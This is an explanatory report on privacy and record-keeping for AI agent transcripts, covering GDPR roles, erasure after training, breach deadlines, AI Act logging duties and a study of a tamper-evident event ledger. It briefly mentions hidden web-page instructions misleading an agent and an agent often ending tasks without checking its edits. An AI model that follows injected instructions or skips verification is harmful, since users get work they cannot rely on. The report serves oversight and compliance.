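With protected traces, all three scores were below the 68.0% that agents reached unaided, perhaps because vague examples distracted the agents. The main results omit the answer-only policy, so they don't show how much more a protected trace reveals than the answer alone.

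Some leakage also doesn't show up in the averages. The rewriting left 29.4% of the listed details in place. On the hardest tasks, where know-how matters most, a skill written from protected traces raised the score from 51.3% to 56.1%. In a test with one model, giving the agent eight protected traces as examples raised the share of tasks it fully solved from 49.8% to 52.5%. A competitor who obtained thousands of traces might recover more.

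Still, the list of details made a large difference. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite traces without the list, a skill written from the rewritten traces transferred 51.6% of the know-how in a test with one model. Protected traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the evidence an auditor might want, such as tool names and final answers. That may be enough for an outside engineer who needs to see where a run failed, but not for someone checking whether the agent applied the right threshold, so the company would need to keep the original as well.

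The researchers also planted harmless habits in some traces, such as an unnecessary check at the start of a task, to detect whether someone had trained a model on those traces. The simplest habit appeared in at least 93.6% of test runs by models trained on the marked traces, and in at most 1.9% of runs by models not trained on them. Xu and colleagues regard this as statistical evidence of copying, not proof of ownership.

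A company may also have a legal claim against someone who copies its methods. Trade secret law in the EU and the United States protects commercially valuable information only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can meet that requirement while sharing raw traces with a vendor under a confidentiality agreement, but not if it publishes them. Letting them circulate without restrictions weakens its claim.

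### When pseudonymised data are personal

EU data protection law covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with further information kept separately, such as a list matching codes to names. Data are anonymous, and the law does not cover them, if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

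The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) explains in *Between Nuance and Caution* that each comment carried a random 33-character code, and that Deloitte could not access the data linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

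The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the comments met that part of the test for personal data. Pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments. Since the SRB could identify the people who wrote them, it had to tell those people about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

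The EDPS (2025) noted in its pleading that the law counts means of identification that could be used by the controller "or by another person". On a strict reading, the SRB's list would make the comments personal data for Deloitte too. The Court rejected that as a general rule, but a recipient can treat data as anonymous only if it can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other data, as Stalla-Bourdillon explains. The second condition is harder to meet for transcripts, because Li needed only the interviews and the public web. No court decided whether Deloitte met these conditions, because both parties withdrew the case after the CJEU sent it back, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*.

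In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation. Under the draft, distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently counts as identifying them, even without a name. A contract that forbids a recipient to identify people is useful but does not by itself make data anonymous. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identification, so data that are anonymous today may not remain so.

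In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a test based on each holder's means to the General Data Protection Regulation. Member states' negotiators removed the test from a draft dated 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The compromise text of 21 May also omitted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The proposal was still before the Council in June, so the Court's ruling remained the main guide.

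### Notion's transcripts in the hands of Notion, Fireworks and a thief

Notion described most of the unlabelled chats stolen from Fireworks as "unattributable". Whether they were personal data must be assessed separately for each holder.

The stolen chats were very probably personal data for Notion. Notion can argue that nothing outside the text of the chats tied them to anyone, and that matching a chat to a workspace identifies a customer, which is often a company and not a person. But Notion was able to show affected customers their own data, and it could also find the people who wrote the chats by comparing the stolen text with chats stored under users' accounts. If a workspace has only one user, the workspace alone is enough to identify that person.

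Fireworks could compare itself to Deloitte, since it received text without the accounts behind it and only had to sort the chats into categories. But it was sorting them for Notion's Insights feature, and the EDPB's draft guidance says that a company processing data on another's behalf must judge whether people can be identified from the other company's perspective. Otherwise, firms could escape the law by outsourcing. If Notion was acting for its business customers, the conclusion would probably be the same, because an employer can often recognise its own staff's chats. Fireworks could reply that the guidance is only a draft and that the Court declined to decide whether Deloitte was a processor, but a vendor would be unwise to rely on those arguments. Fireworks would have a better case if it had been free to use the chats for its own purposes, because then its own means of identification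 would count.

The thief did not have Notion's accounts or, for most workspaces, any labels. Many workplace chats concern private documents that no web search would find, and even among interviewees who had described their jobs, Wen and Li accepted matches for only 3.4%. A group looking for access keys might also have little interest in who wrote a chat. However, the EDPB includes cybercriminals among the people who may matter, accepts that some will use unlawful means, and warns against relying on a lack of motive. Users may have typed their own names, their clients' names or details of an unusual project. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each profile, which a thief could afford for chats that looked valuable.

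Most of the chats may well have been anonymous to the thief, but the collection probably wasn't. If one chat in a thousand identified someone, 10,000 chats would expose about ten people. The EDPB treats a mixed dataset as personal unless its holder handles the parts separately. The thief's abilities affect how much harm the breach could do, but data protection law applied to Notion regardless, because the chats were already personal data for Notion.

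## Data protection law when a transcript passes through several companies

When a session contains personal data, each company that handles the transcript has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Those duties depend on whether the company is the controller, a processor or a sub-processor (a processor's own supplier). One company can hold two roles for the same transcript, and it takes on a new role when it starts using the text for its own purposes.

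In an invented example, a developer at a Dutch furniture retailer asks a coding agent to find out why some parcels are going to customers' old addresses. The agent queries the orders table and gets back 40 rows with names, home addresses and delivery notes. One note reads, "Leave it with number 12, I'm in hospital until Thursday." The retailer rents the agent from a US company (the agent company), which sends every request to a US model provider. The agent company also copies a sample of its customers' sessions, including this one, to a training vendor in India, which cleans and labels them.

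### Who is responsible at each transfer

The retailer is the controller because it collected the addresses and chose to let an agent read them. The agent company is its processor, and the model provider is a sub-processor. In its guidelines *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, assigns the same roles to a company that supplies a whole agent and to a model service that receives personal data during a task. It asks what role a supplier would have if an employee did the work without an agent.

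The vendor's role depends on what the sample is for. If the agent company uses it to debug the retailer's service, the vendor is another sub-processor. If the agent company uses it to train its own model, it has chosen a new purpose, and Article 28 makes it a controller for that use. The vendor is then the agent company's processor rather than the retailer's sub-processor.

| Transfer | Work for the retailer only | Training a supplier's own model |
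|---|---|---|
| Retailer to agent company | Controller to processor | Controller to controller |
| Agent company to model provider | Processor to sub-processor | The provider is a controller if it trains its own model |
| Agent company to training vendor | Processor to sub-processor | Controller to processor, if the model is the agent company's |

The roles follow from what each company does, so the agent company is a controller for the training even if the contract calls it a "processor". It needs its own legal basis for the training. It must also answer customers' requests, report breaches and, unless an exception applies, tell customers about the training. The retailer has to justify handing over customers' details for another company's product. If the two companies planned the training together, for example to build a model that the retailer would use and the agent company would sell,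 they would probably be joint controllers.

Real arrangements are often less clear. In a January 2026 report, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, listed new risks of agents, including the difficulty of assigning these roles.

### Applying the principles to the session

Under Article 5, a company may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The customers gave their addresses so that the retailer could deliver furniture, and repairing a fault that misdirects parcels serves the same purpose. For a legal basis under Article 6, the retailer can probably rely on its contracts with the customers or on its legitimate interest in working software. The AEPD considers that an agent needs no separate legal basis if it adds no further processing. But an agent that leaves the rows in several companies' files arguably does add some, since a developer could have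 run the same query without saving the results.

Article 5 also requires data minimisation, which means using only the data the task needs. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, which someone could do by asking the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The retailer's agent could have counted the orders in which the address was older than the customer's latest change, then examined one or two of them. It did not need the delivery notes. The retailer can enforce this by giving the agent a restricted view of the database without names or notes, which is more reliable than asking it to be careful.

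Each copy needs its own retention period. Tax law may require the retailer to keep invoices for years, but that doesn't justify keeping a debugging session that contains the same addresses. Once the developer has confirmed the repair, the retailer would need another specific reason to keep the rows.

Training is much harder to justify. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, Article 6 looks at its link to the old one, the context, the kind of data, the consequences for people and any safeguards. A furniture buyer's address has no obvious link to a coding model, and buyers wouldn't expect that use. The agent company would probably rely on legitimate interest, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out three conditions:

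- The company pursues a legitimate interest. Building a better coding agent could qualify.
- It needs the personal data for that interest. A model can learn to repair address handling just as well from invented addresses, so this condition probably fails.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. The customers know nothing about the agent, which counts against it.

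The EDPB's draft covers data that companies collect from websites, and it recommends considering synthetic data before collecting anything. The retailer's customers never published their addresses, so their objection should be at least as strong as that of people whose data was taken from websites. Legitimate interest alone would not justify using the hospital note, because Article 9 requires a further justification for health data. The agent company could make a reasonable case for training on the session after replacing the customers' details, but it would struggle to justify training on the unedited session.

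Ireland's regulator has now ruled out such training on private messages. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several technology companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from people's private message services, but committed not to after the regulator objected. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and "not compliant with the GDPR". The statement doesn't name the companies, and it concerns email and direct messages, not order tables. But one of its reasons, that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know about the agent, also applies to the furniture buyers. The regulator also reminds individuals that they can opt out of training, though a buyer with no account at the agent company won't find that setting.

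### Contracts, security and transfers abroad

Article 28 requires a contract that binds the agent company to the retailer's documented instructions. The contract must also cover confidentiality, security, help with customers' requests, audits, and deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The agent company needs the retailer's authorisation to use sub-processors. If that authorisation is general, the agent company must tell the retailer about each new sub-processor so that the retailer can object. The agent company must impose the same data protection duties on its sub-processors, and it remains liable to the retailer if they fail to meet those duties.

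These rules leave a gap for training. If the agent company treats the sample as its own business, it may leave the training vendor off its list of sub-processors, and a retailer that checks only the list won't know about the vendor. The retailer should therefore ask about copies held for any purpose and agree a deletion date for each, because a duty to delete "when the service ends" may not take effect for years.

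Article 32 requires controllers and processors to match their security to the risk, through measures such as encryption, restricted access and regular testing. They also have to agree who is responsible for what. In August 2026 the ICO reprimanded ACRO, the UK's criminal records office, after a breach that may have affected 10,920 people. According to the privacy software vendor Dastra, the regulator found that ACRO and its service providers had not clearly divided their responsibilities, and that nobody monitored alerts adequately. For the retailer's sessions, the contracts should specify which company redacts the sample, which watches for unusual downloads and which rotates any exposed keys.

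Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. The retailer can send data to a US company that has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. To send data to other US companies or to the vendor in India, it would normally need standard contractual clauses, an EU template that commits the recipient to European protections. It would also need to assess whether local law undermines those protections. The template has different versions depending on the roles of the sender and recipient. If the agent company begins training its own model, the version for sending data to a processor no longer fits.

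Storing the sample in Frankfurt would not prevent a transfer, because access by the vendor's staff in India also counts as one. The retailer could avoid all of these transfers by running the agent and the model on its own machines. The AEPD notes that this also removes the need to work out the roles of outside suppliers.

### When a customer asks for her data

Anna de Wit, one of the 40 customers, has never used the agent. Under Article 15 she can ask the retailer for a copy of her personal data, and ask how long it keeps the data and who has received it. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can generally insist on the recipients' actual names. The retailer has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The AEPD warns that agents' logs may contain data about people who were never supposed to be part of the task, and expects companies to design their systems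 so that they can answer requests from those people.

Her data is hard to find. Her name and address appear in the rows the query returned, but the agent then referred to her as "customer 48213" and copied her street into a test file. A search for "de Wit" finds the rows, misses the later passages and brings up other people with the same surname. The vendor's filter may have removed her name but left her house number and postcode, in which case the same search of the vendor's copy would find nothing. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it is unable to identify her does not have to respond until she supplies details that make identification possible, and her address might be enough.

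CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by France's advisory council on AI published on the site of the French regulator, the CNIL, describes the same problem from the individual's side. People may not know which agent collected their data, where it stored them or which company to ask. For the processing the retailer controls, Anna can ask the retailer, and its processors have to help. But the agent company controls the training copy, so the retailer should at least name the agent company as a recipient and tell her that it holds this copy.

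The retailer could make the search easier by recording the customer numbers that each query returns, next to the session's identifier. A lookup for 48213 would then find the session even where the transcript doesn't mention her name. This index is also personal data, because it shows which customers' records each developer's agent has read, so it needs restricted access and the same deletion date as the sessions. It would miss people whose details the agent found in emails or documents. To find them, the retailer would need to search for several identifiers at once and have somebody read the results.

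A short retention period would avoid most of this work. If the retailer deleted sessions after 14 days, it would have no transcript to look for when a customer asked about last year's order. But it can't let a session expire to avoid answering a request it has already received.

Anna is entitled only to her own data in the transcript. The retailer has to remove the details of the other 39 customers, and it can withhold code that contains trade secrets. The AEPD points out that an access request can also cover employees' prompts to an agent, so the developer could ask for months of recorded instructions.

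### Erasing data after training

Anna then asks the retailer to erase her data. Under Article 17 it can keep the invoice that tax law requires, but it no longer needs her address in an old debugging session. It must delete that copy and tell every recipient to do the same, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. What the agent company can do about the training copy depends on how far the work has gone:

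- **Before training:** it can delete the session, or replace her row with invented details.
- **After the dataset has been used:** it can still remove her row from the dataset, which protects her in later training runs.
- **In the finished model:** there is no row to remove. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and no particular weight contains Anna's address.

The model may still be able to reproduce Anna's address. Models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears only once in their training data, and an agent resends the session's history with every request. If the dataset stores each request as a separate example, the address appears in many of them. The agent company can reduce the risk by storing each session only once.

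The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must therefore assess each model individually, and an erasure request doesn't automatically oblige a company to retrain. The agent company might block the address in the model's output, leave it out of the next version, or try to make the model "unlearn" it, which can leave traces. If the training was unlawful, the EDPB accepts that a regulator could order the company to erase the dataset or even the model.

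No regulator has fully solved this problem. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) reports that the ICO regards removing someone's details from a trained model as an open question. CIANum notes that the CNIL has found it difficult even to identify and delete personal data in training sets. The retailer has the most control before anyone trains on the session, so it should prohibit training in the contract or require the agent company to replace customers' details first.

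### A breach that grows over eight days

Now suppose an intruder copies a folder from the training vendor, and the vendor changes its account of the breach twice, much as Fireworks revised what it told Notion. In this version, the agent company keeps the sample only to debug the retailer's service, so the retailer is the controller.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 18:00 | The vendor tells the agent company that the folder held only synthetic test data. |
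| Friday, 10:00 | The agent company passes this on to the retailer. |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The agent company reports that the folder also held real sessions, perhaps including the retailer's. |
| Friday, 17:00 | The agent company confirms that the folder contained the session with the 40 customers. |

Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. The controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The EDPB's breach guidelines define awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. A controller may investigate briefly before it is considered aware, but it is considered aware once its processor has informed it.

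On the first Friday the retailer has nothing to report, because synthetic data are not about real people. It should still ask how the vendor knows the data are synthetic, and keep the answer. If Tuesday's message made the retailer aware of a breach, the deadline is 14:00 on the second Friday, three hours before the agent company confirms anything. The retailer could argue that "perhaps" is not reasonable certainty and that the 72 hours began only with the confirmation. A regulator might reply that the retailer knew its sessions were in the sample and could have checked its own copies the same evening.

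The sensible course is to send a preliminary notice before 14:00 on the second Friday. Article 33 lets a controller supply information in stages, and the EDPB's guidelines say there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. If the retailer later confirms the breach, it adds that to the notice and doesn't get another 72 hours. According to the IAPP, the EDPB plans to produce templates for breach notifications. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only where the risk is high. Under that proposal, this retailer would have had until Saturday afternoon and might not have had to give notice.

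Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. A name and address might not reach that level, since many are easy to find. The hospital note is more serious because it reveals something about the customer's health and when the house may be empty. The retailer should warn that customer promptly and could reasonably write to all 40. A record of customer numbers would also help it identify them. If the intruder had taken only encrypted files without the key, the retailer would probably not have to write to anyone.

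If the sample was for the agent company's own model, the agent company is the controller of the stolen copy, and its own 72 hours start when the vendor's report makes it reasonably certain that a breach occurred. It may have to notify furniture buyers who have never heard of it. If it has no establishment in the EU, the EDPB expects it to notify the regulator in every member state where affected people live. Because it doesn't hold that copy as the retailer's processor, Article 33 doesn't require it to tell the retailer. The retailer's contract should therefore require prompt notice of any breach involving the retailer's sessions, whichever role the agent company holds.

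### Where regulators differ on agents

European regulators agree that data protection law applies in full to agents. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). But regulators are at different stages of working out the details. The ICO's January 2026 report was expressly not guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*), while the AEPD published 71 pages of guidelines in February. In July, CIANum suggested that the EDPB write recommendations for companies that develop or deploy agents. The EDPB was preparing joint guidelines with the Commission on how the EU's AI Act and data protection law interact, for publication in 2026 (EDPB, 2026).

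The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October, with 30 questions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code. Several questions concern points that the retailer's case leaves uncertain. The ICO asks what developers should tell the companies that deploy their agents, so that those companies can establish who is controller and who is processor. It also asks for real examples of how companies decided that a new purpose was compatible with the original one.

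The regulators differ most clearly on how much transcripts should record. The ICO is asking for evidence on structured logs that identify the agent behind each action and reveal any tampering. CIANum wants users to be able to reconstruct every task, including the personal data involved, the outside services contacted and the order of events. The AEPD is more concerned about what logs collect incidentally, and it recommends measures including strict retention periods and selective limits on logging. A complete, tamper-proof record of the retailer's session would satisfy CIANum but make Anna's address very difficult to erase. Recording that the agent read customer 48213's row, but leaving out the address, would largely meet both aims.

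CIANum also describes a system that deletes an agent's working context when the task ends, leaving only a separate memory. The coding agents in this field instead save the context as a session file, and suppliers may keep their own copies. A company that followed the note's advice to partition and expire agents' memories could still have years of transcripts on disk.

The AEPD accepts that a supplier could lawfully reuse data to retrain a model, and expects the controller to check. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) rejects such reuse outright for private communications. The two positions are compatible because the AEPD was writing about reuse in general, but a company whose agents read email should follow the DPC's. The DPC's September report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on legal basis and data minimisation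 but none on agents.

The Council of Europe, whose human rights treaties cover many countries outside the EU, planned to adopt privacy guidelines on chatbots and agents in November (Rijo, 2026, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*). CIANum had found that the May draft did not address every problem agents raise.

### The same breach in the United States

If the retailer and its customers were American, no general federal privacy law would apply. Around 20 states have broad privacy statutes, most of which distinguish businesses from their service providers, much as the GDPR distinguishes controllers from processors. California lets a service provider use personal information internally to improve the service it gives the business, but not to perform services for others. The agent company would struggle to justify under that rule training a coding model on the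 retailer's sessions and selling it to everyone.

California also gives consumers a right to delete information that a business collected from them, and the business must pass the request to its service providers. A Californian in Anna's position could ask the retailer to delete the address she typed at checkout, but not necessarily facts it obtained from someone else.

State breach laws cover much less than the GDPR. All 50 states have one, but they generally protect only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank account number and its access code. In most states, a company would not have to notify anyone about the theft of 39 names and addresses. California's list includes medical information, so the hospital note might require a letter to that one customer. Since January 2026, California has given businesses 30 days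 from discovering a breach to tell the people affected. A company that holds data for another must tell the owner immediately after discovering the breach.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its cases often depend on what a company promised. If the agent company told customers that it did not train on their sessions but trained on them anyway, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models about this in January 2024. If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

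The FTC has obtained strong remedies in such cases. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant. The government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's voice recordings, the company kept written transcripts in some of its databases.

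## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the case for smaller records

Data protection law gives companies good reason to delete transcripts early, but the EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months. The conflict is limited because the logging duties apply only to certain AI systems and concern records of events, which don't have to include the full text of a session.

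### What high-risk systems must record

Under Article 12 of the Act, any system classed as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, gives three purposes for these records:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after release
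- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 12 lists the events to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These systems must record at least when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who checked the result.

Providers, under Article 19, and deployers, under Article 26(6), must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A supplier that hosts an agent will usually hold the agent's logs, while a company that runs the agent on its own servers will hold them itself. If both have copies, both must keep them. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text reproduced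 in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*.

### Agents outside the logging duties

The Act can class a system as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I lists the products, which include medical devices and machinery.

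An ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside both groups, because its purpose is to write and repair software. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also narrowed the product group. Under it, a system intended only for functions such as user assistance or automation doesn't count as a safety component. The Act wouldn't require logging for the agent that repaired the clinic software firm's import job, even though the agent read patients' records, because the classification depends on a system's purpose. Data protection law covers the sensitivity of the data a system reads.

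A company can change that purpose. Suppose the Dutch furniture retailer from the earlier example connects its coding agent to a recruitment inbox and has the agent rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Ranking applicants is an Annex III use, and under Article 25 a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose counts as its provider. The retailer would have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. A tool that reads developers' transcripts to judge their performance could also be high-risk, since Annex III covers the evaluation of workers.

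For most coding transcripts, though, the Act sets no minimum period. A company that keeps them for six months needs some other reason.

### Application dates and the unfinished standard

Nobody has to comply with the logging duties yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later, but the Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Omnibus also clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The grace period generally lasts until a system's design changes significantly, so an agent whose provider keeps replacing the underlying model might not qualify for long.

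The Omnibus cites delays to technical standards as one reason for the changes. Two draft standards cover logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, which includes part of the draft, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply.

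The European standards bodies can skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends in approval, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments would then have to wait for the next version. After publication, the European Commission will review each standard before listing it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only then can a company that follows the standard be presumed to comply with the Act. A companion standard on quality management is further ahead, since the standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

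### Does the Act require the full text?

Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or transcripts. It expressly requires input data only for remote biometric identification, and then only for searches that produced a match. The European draft also supports a narrow reading of the article. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account" of how the system functioned, so that an authority or the provider can check that it stayed within its intended purpose.

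But some systems will probably have to keep some of the text. The 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists the data itself as an optional part of a log entry and lets companies limit what they log to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data. It still requires them to log inputs or outputs relevant to detecting an event. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends a log that helps identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, which is difficult without keeping the inputs.

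An event log for the retailer's recruitment agent could record each application's number, the model version, the rank, who reviewed it and whether that person overruled the agent. This would reveal a reviewer who approved 300 rankings in ten minutes, but checking whether the agent marked an applicant down for a career break would require the application and the agent's explanation. The retailer could keep both in its recruitment system and put only a reference in the log. But if it deletes rejected applications after four weeks, the reference won't help someone who complains in the third month.

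Six months may not be long enough in such a case. For systems that could cause irreversible harm, the European draft requires companies to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed.

All of this is compatible with storage limitation, the GDPR rule against keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The AI Act's legal obligation to keep a log justifies keeping the personal data that the log needs, but not the rest of the session. The retailer could delete full sessions after two weeks, keep the event log for six months, and keep the applications and explanations for as long as complaints are likely.

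The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a good reason to record different things, but not necessarily more text. An entry showing who delegated a task, who approved the result and when takes little space.

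### The Soei study

Khan and Kumar K S tested how small a useful record of coding sessions could be. Their October 2026 study used every Copilot agent session that the VS Code editor had saved on Khan's workstation at Intel since 23 April. The 45 sessions contained 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions. The researchers searched for GitHub, Amazon and Slack tokens, private keys and passwords, and flagged 1,326 records in 16 sessions.

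The five high-confidence tokens appeared 208 times in 11 sessions, so rotating them would take far less work than removing every copy.

The researchers' alternative, Soei, reads the transcripts and builds an event log called a ledger. For each type of event, the program has a list of fields it may store. Prompts, messages, commands and tool outputs aren't on these lists, so they never enter the ledger. File paths appear only as codes. The program also records whether each requested edit succeeded. Of 3,548 edit requests, 40 did not succeed, and a log of requests alone would have shown those edits as real changes.

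The ledger holds 42,398 events and reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to 15.2 MB. A scan of it found no credential matches. This is stronger evidence that no credentials remain than a clean scan of a redacted transcript would be, because the ledger omits the text where a password of any form would appear.

However, Soei doesn't delete the transcripts it reads. If a company builds a ledger but keeps the original transcripts, an intruder can still find all five tokens.

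### A three-entry hash chain

Soei links its entries so that later changes are detectable. It uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. Each entry's hash is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means that the program joins the two before hashing them. The clinic software firm's session might begin with these entries. The hashes are invented and shortened from 64 characters to four.

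| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, read import settings, succeeded | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 09:14:40, queried appointments table, succeeded | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 09:16:05, edited import script, succeeded | 7be0 | d952 |

Suppose someone changes "succeeded" to "failed" in entry 2 to hide the fact that the agent read patients' records. The hash of the altered entry is now 3f08, which doesn't match the stored 7be0. If the person replaces the stored hash as well, entry 3 still lists 7be0 as the previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash, so the person has to rebuild every later entry. When Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the middle of their ledger, the program detected the change.

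Someone who can edit the whole file can easily rebuild the chain. Checking all 42,398 events took 0.34 seconds on a laptop, and recalculating their hashes should take about as long. The firm therefore needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a system that an intruder on the first machine can't alter. If the firm has stored d952 elsewhere, a rebuilt chain won't match it. Even then, the firm can't tell from the chain whether the program left out events or recorded them incorrectly.

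Hash chains also make deletion harder, because removing one entry breaks the link to the next. If the furniture retailer put customer numbers in its ledger, it couldn't erase Anna de Wit's number without breaking the chain. It could instead put a random reference in the ledger and keep her customer number in a separate table, where deleting her row would leave the chain intact. To delete old logs, the retailer could divide the ledger into weekly files, remove each file when it expires and keep only its last hash. Soei already divides its ledger into segments, but its retention policy is still only planned.

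### What an event log cannot answer

The Soei study also shows a disadvantage of discarding text early. Khan and Kumar K S measured how often the agent stopped without checking its last code edit. Their first set of rules gave a figure of 42.1% of code-editing episodes. Khan then read samples of the underlying commands, found checks that the rules had missed, and revised the rules, which lowered the figure to 25.1%. Correcting for the remaining errors gave the estimate of 23.4%.

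These corrections depended on the original transcripts. The researchers' sample ledger entry records that a test ran but not the command that ran it. A company that had kept only a ledger built with the first rules could not have discovered that 42.1% was too high. Companies would be wise to keep the transcripts for a few weeks while someone checks the ledger against them.

The prototype could close some of its gaps without storing any text. It records that a check ran but not whether it passed, which a success code would show. It identifies files by their paths, which don't show which version the agent used, but a hash of the file's contents could identify the version.

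Other questions can be answered only from the text itself. The clinic software firm's ledger would leave out the identities of the ten patients, any hidden instructions on a web page that misled the agent, and the agent's reasons for choosing a particular command. Outside investigators often need the full text for the same reason.

The evidence for Soei is also limited. The sessions came from one person using one agent product, the researchers tested their own prototype, and Khan alone judged the samples. Another company's ledger might take up much more or much less than 20% of the space. The finding that the ledger contains no prompts or tool outputs should hold more reliably elsewhere, because the list of permitted fields excludes them.

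### OpenTelemetry and proposed record formats

Most companies will probably get their agent records from monitoring software, so OpenTelemetry's rules may have more practical effect than Soei. Those rules have become stricter about recording content. An early version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed programs to record prompts and answers as long as users could turn this off. A later version advised against capturing potentially sensitive content by default. In the more recent *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, input and output messages are "Opt-In", so a program should record them only if the user asks.

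Turning on content recording can now add a lot of text at once. The database company Greptime (2026) describes version 1.37 as a turning point because it replaced separate events for each message with three combined fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages. An agent resends its history, so a program that fills in the input field for every request will store a password from early in the session many times. An engineer who wants only the users' prompts will need an additional filter.

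TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that these conventions are still in development and that support for recording content varies between programming languages.

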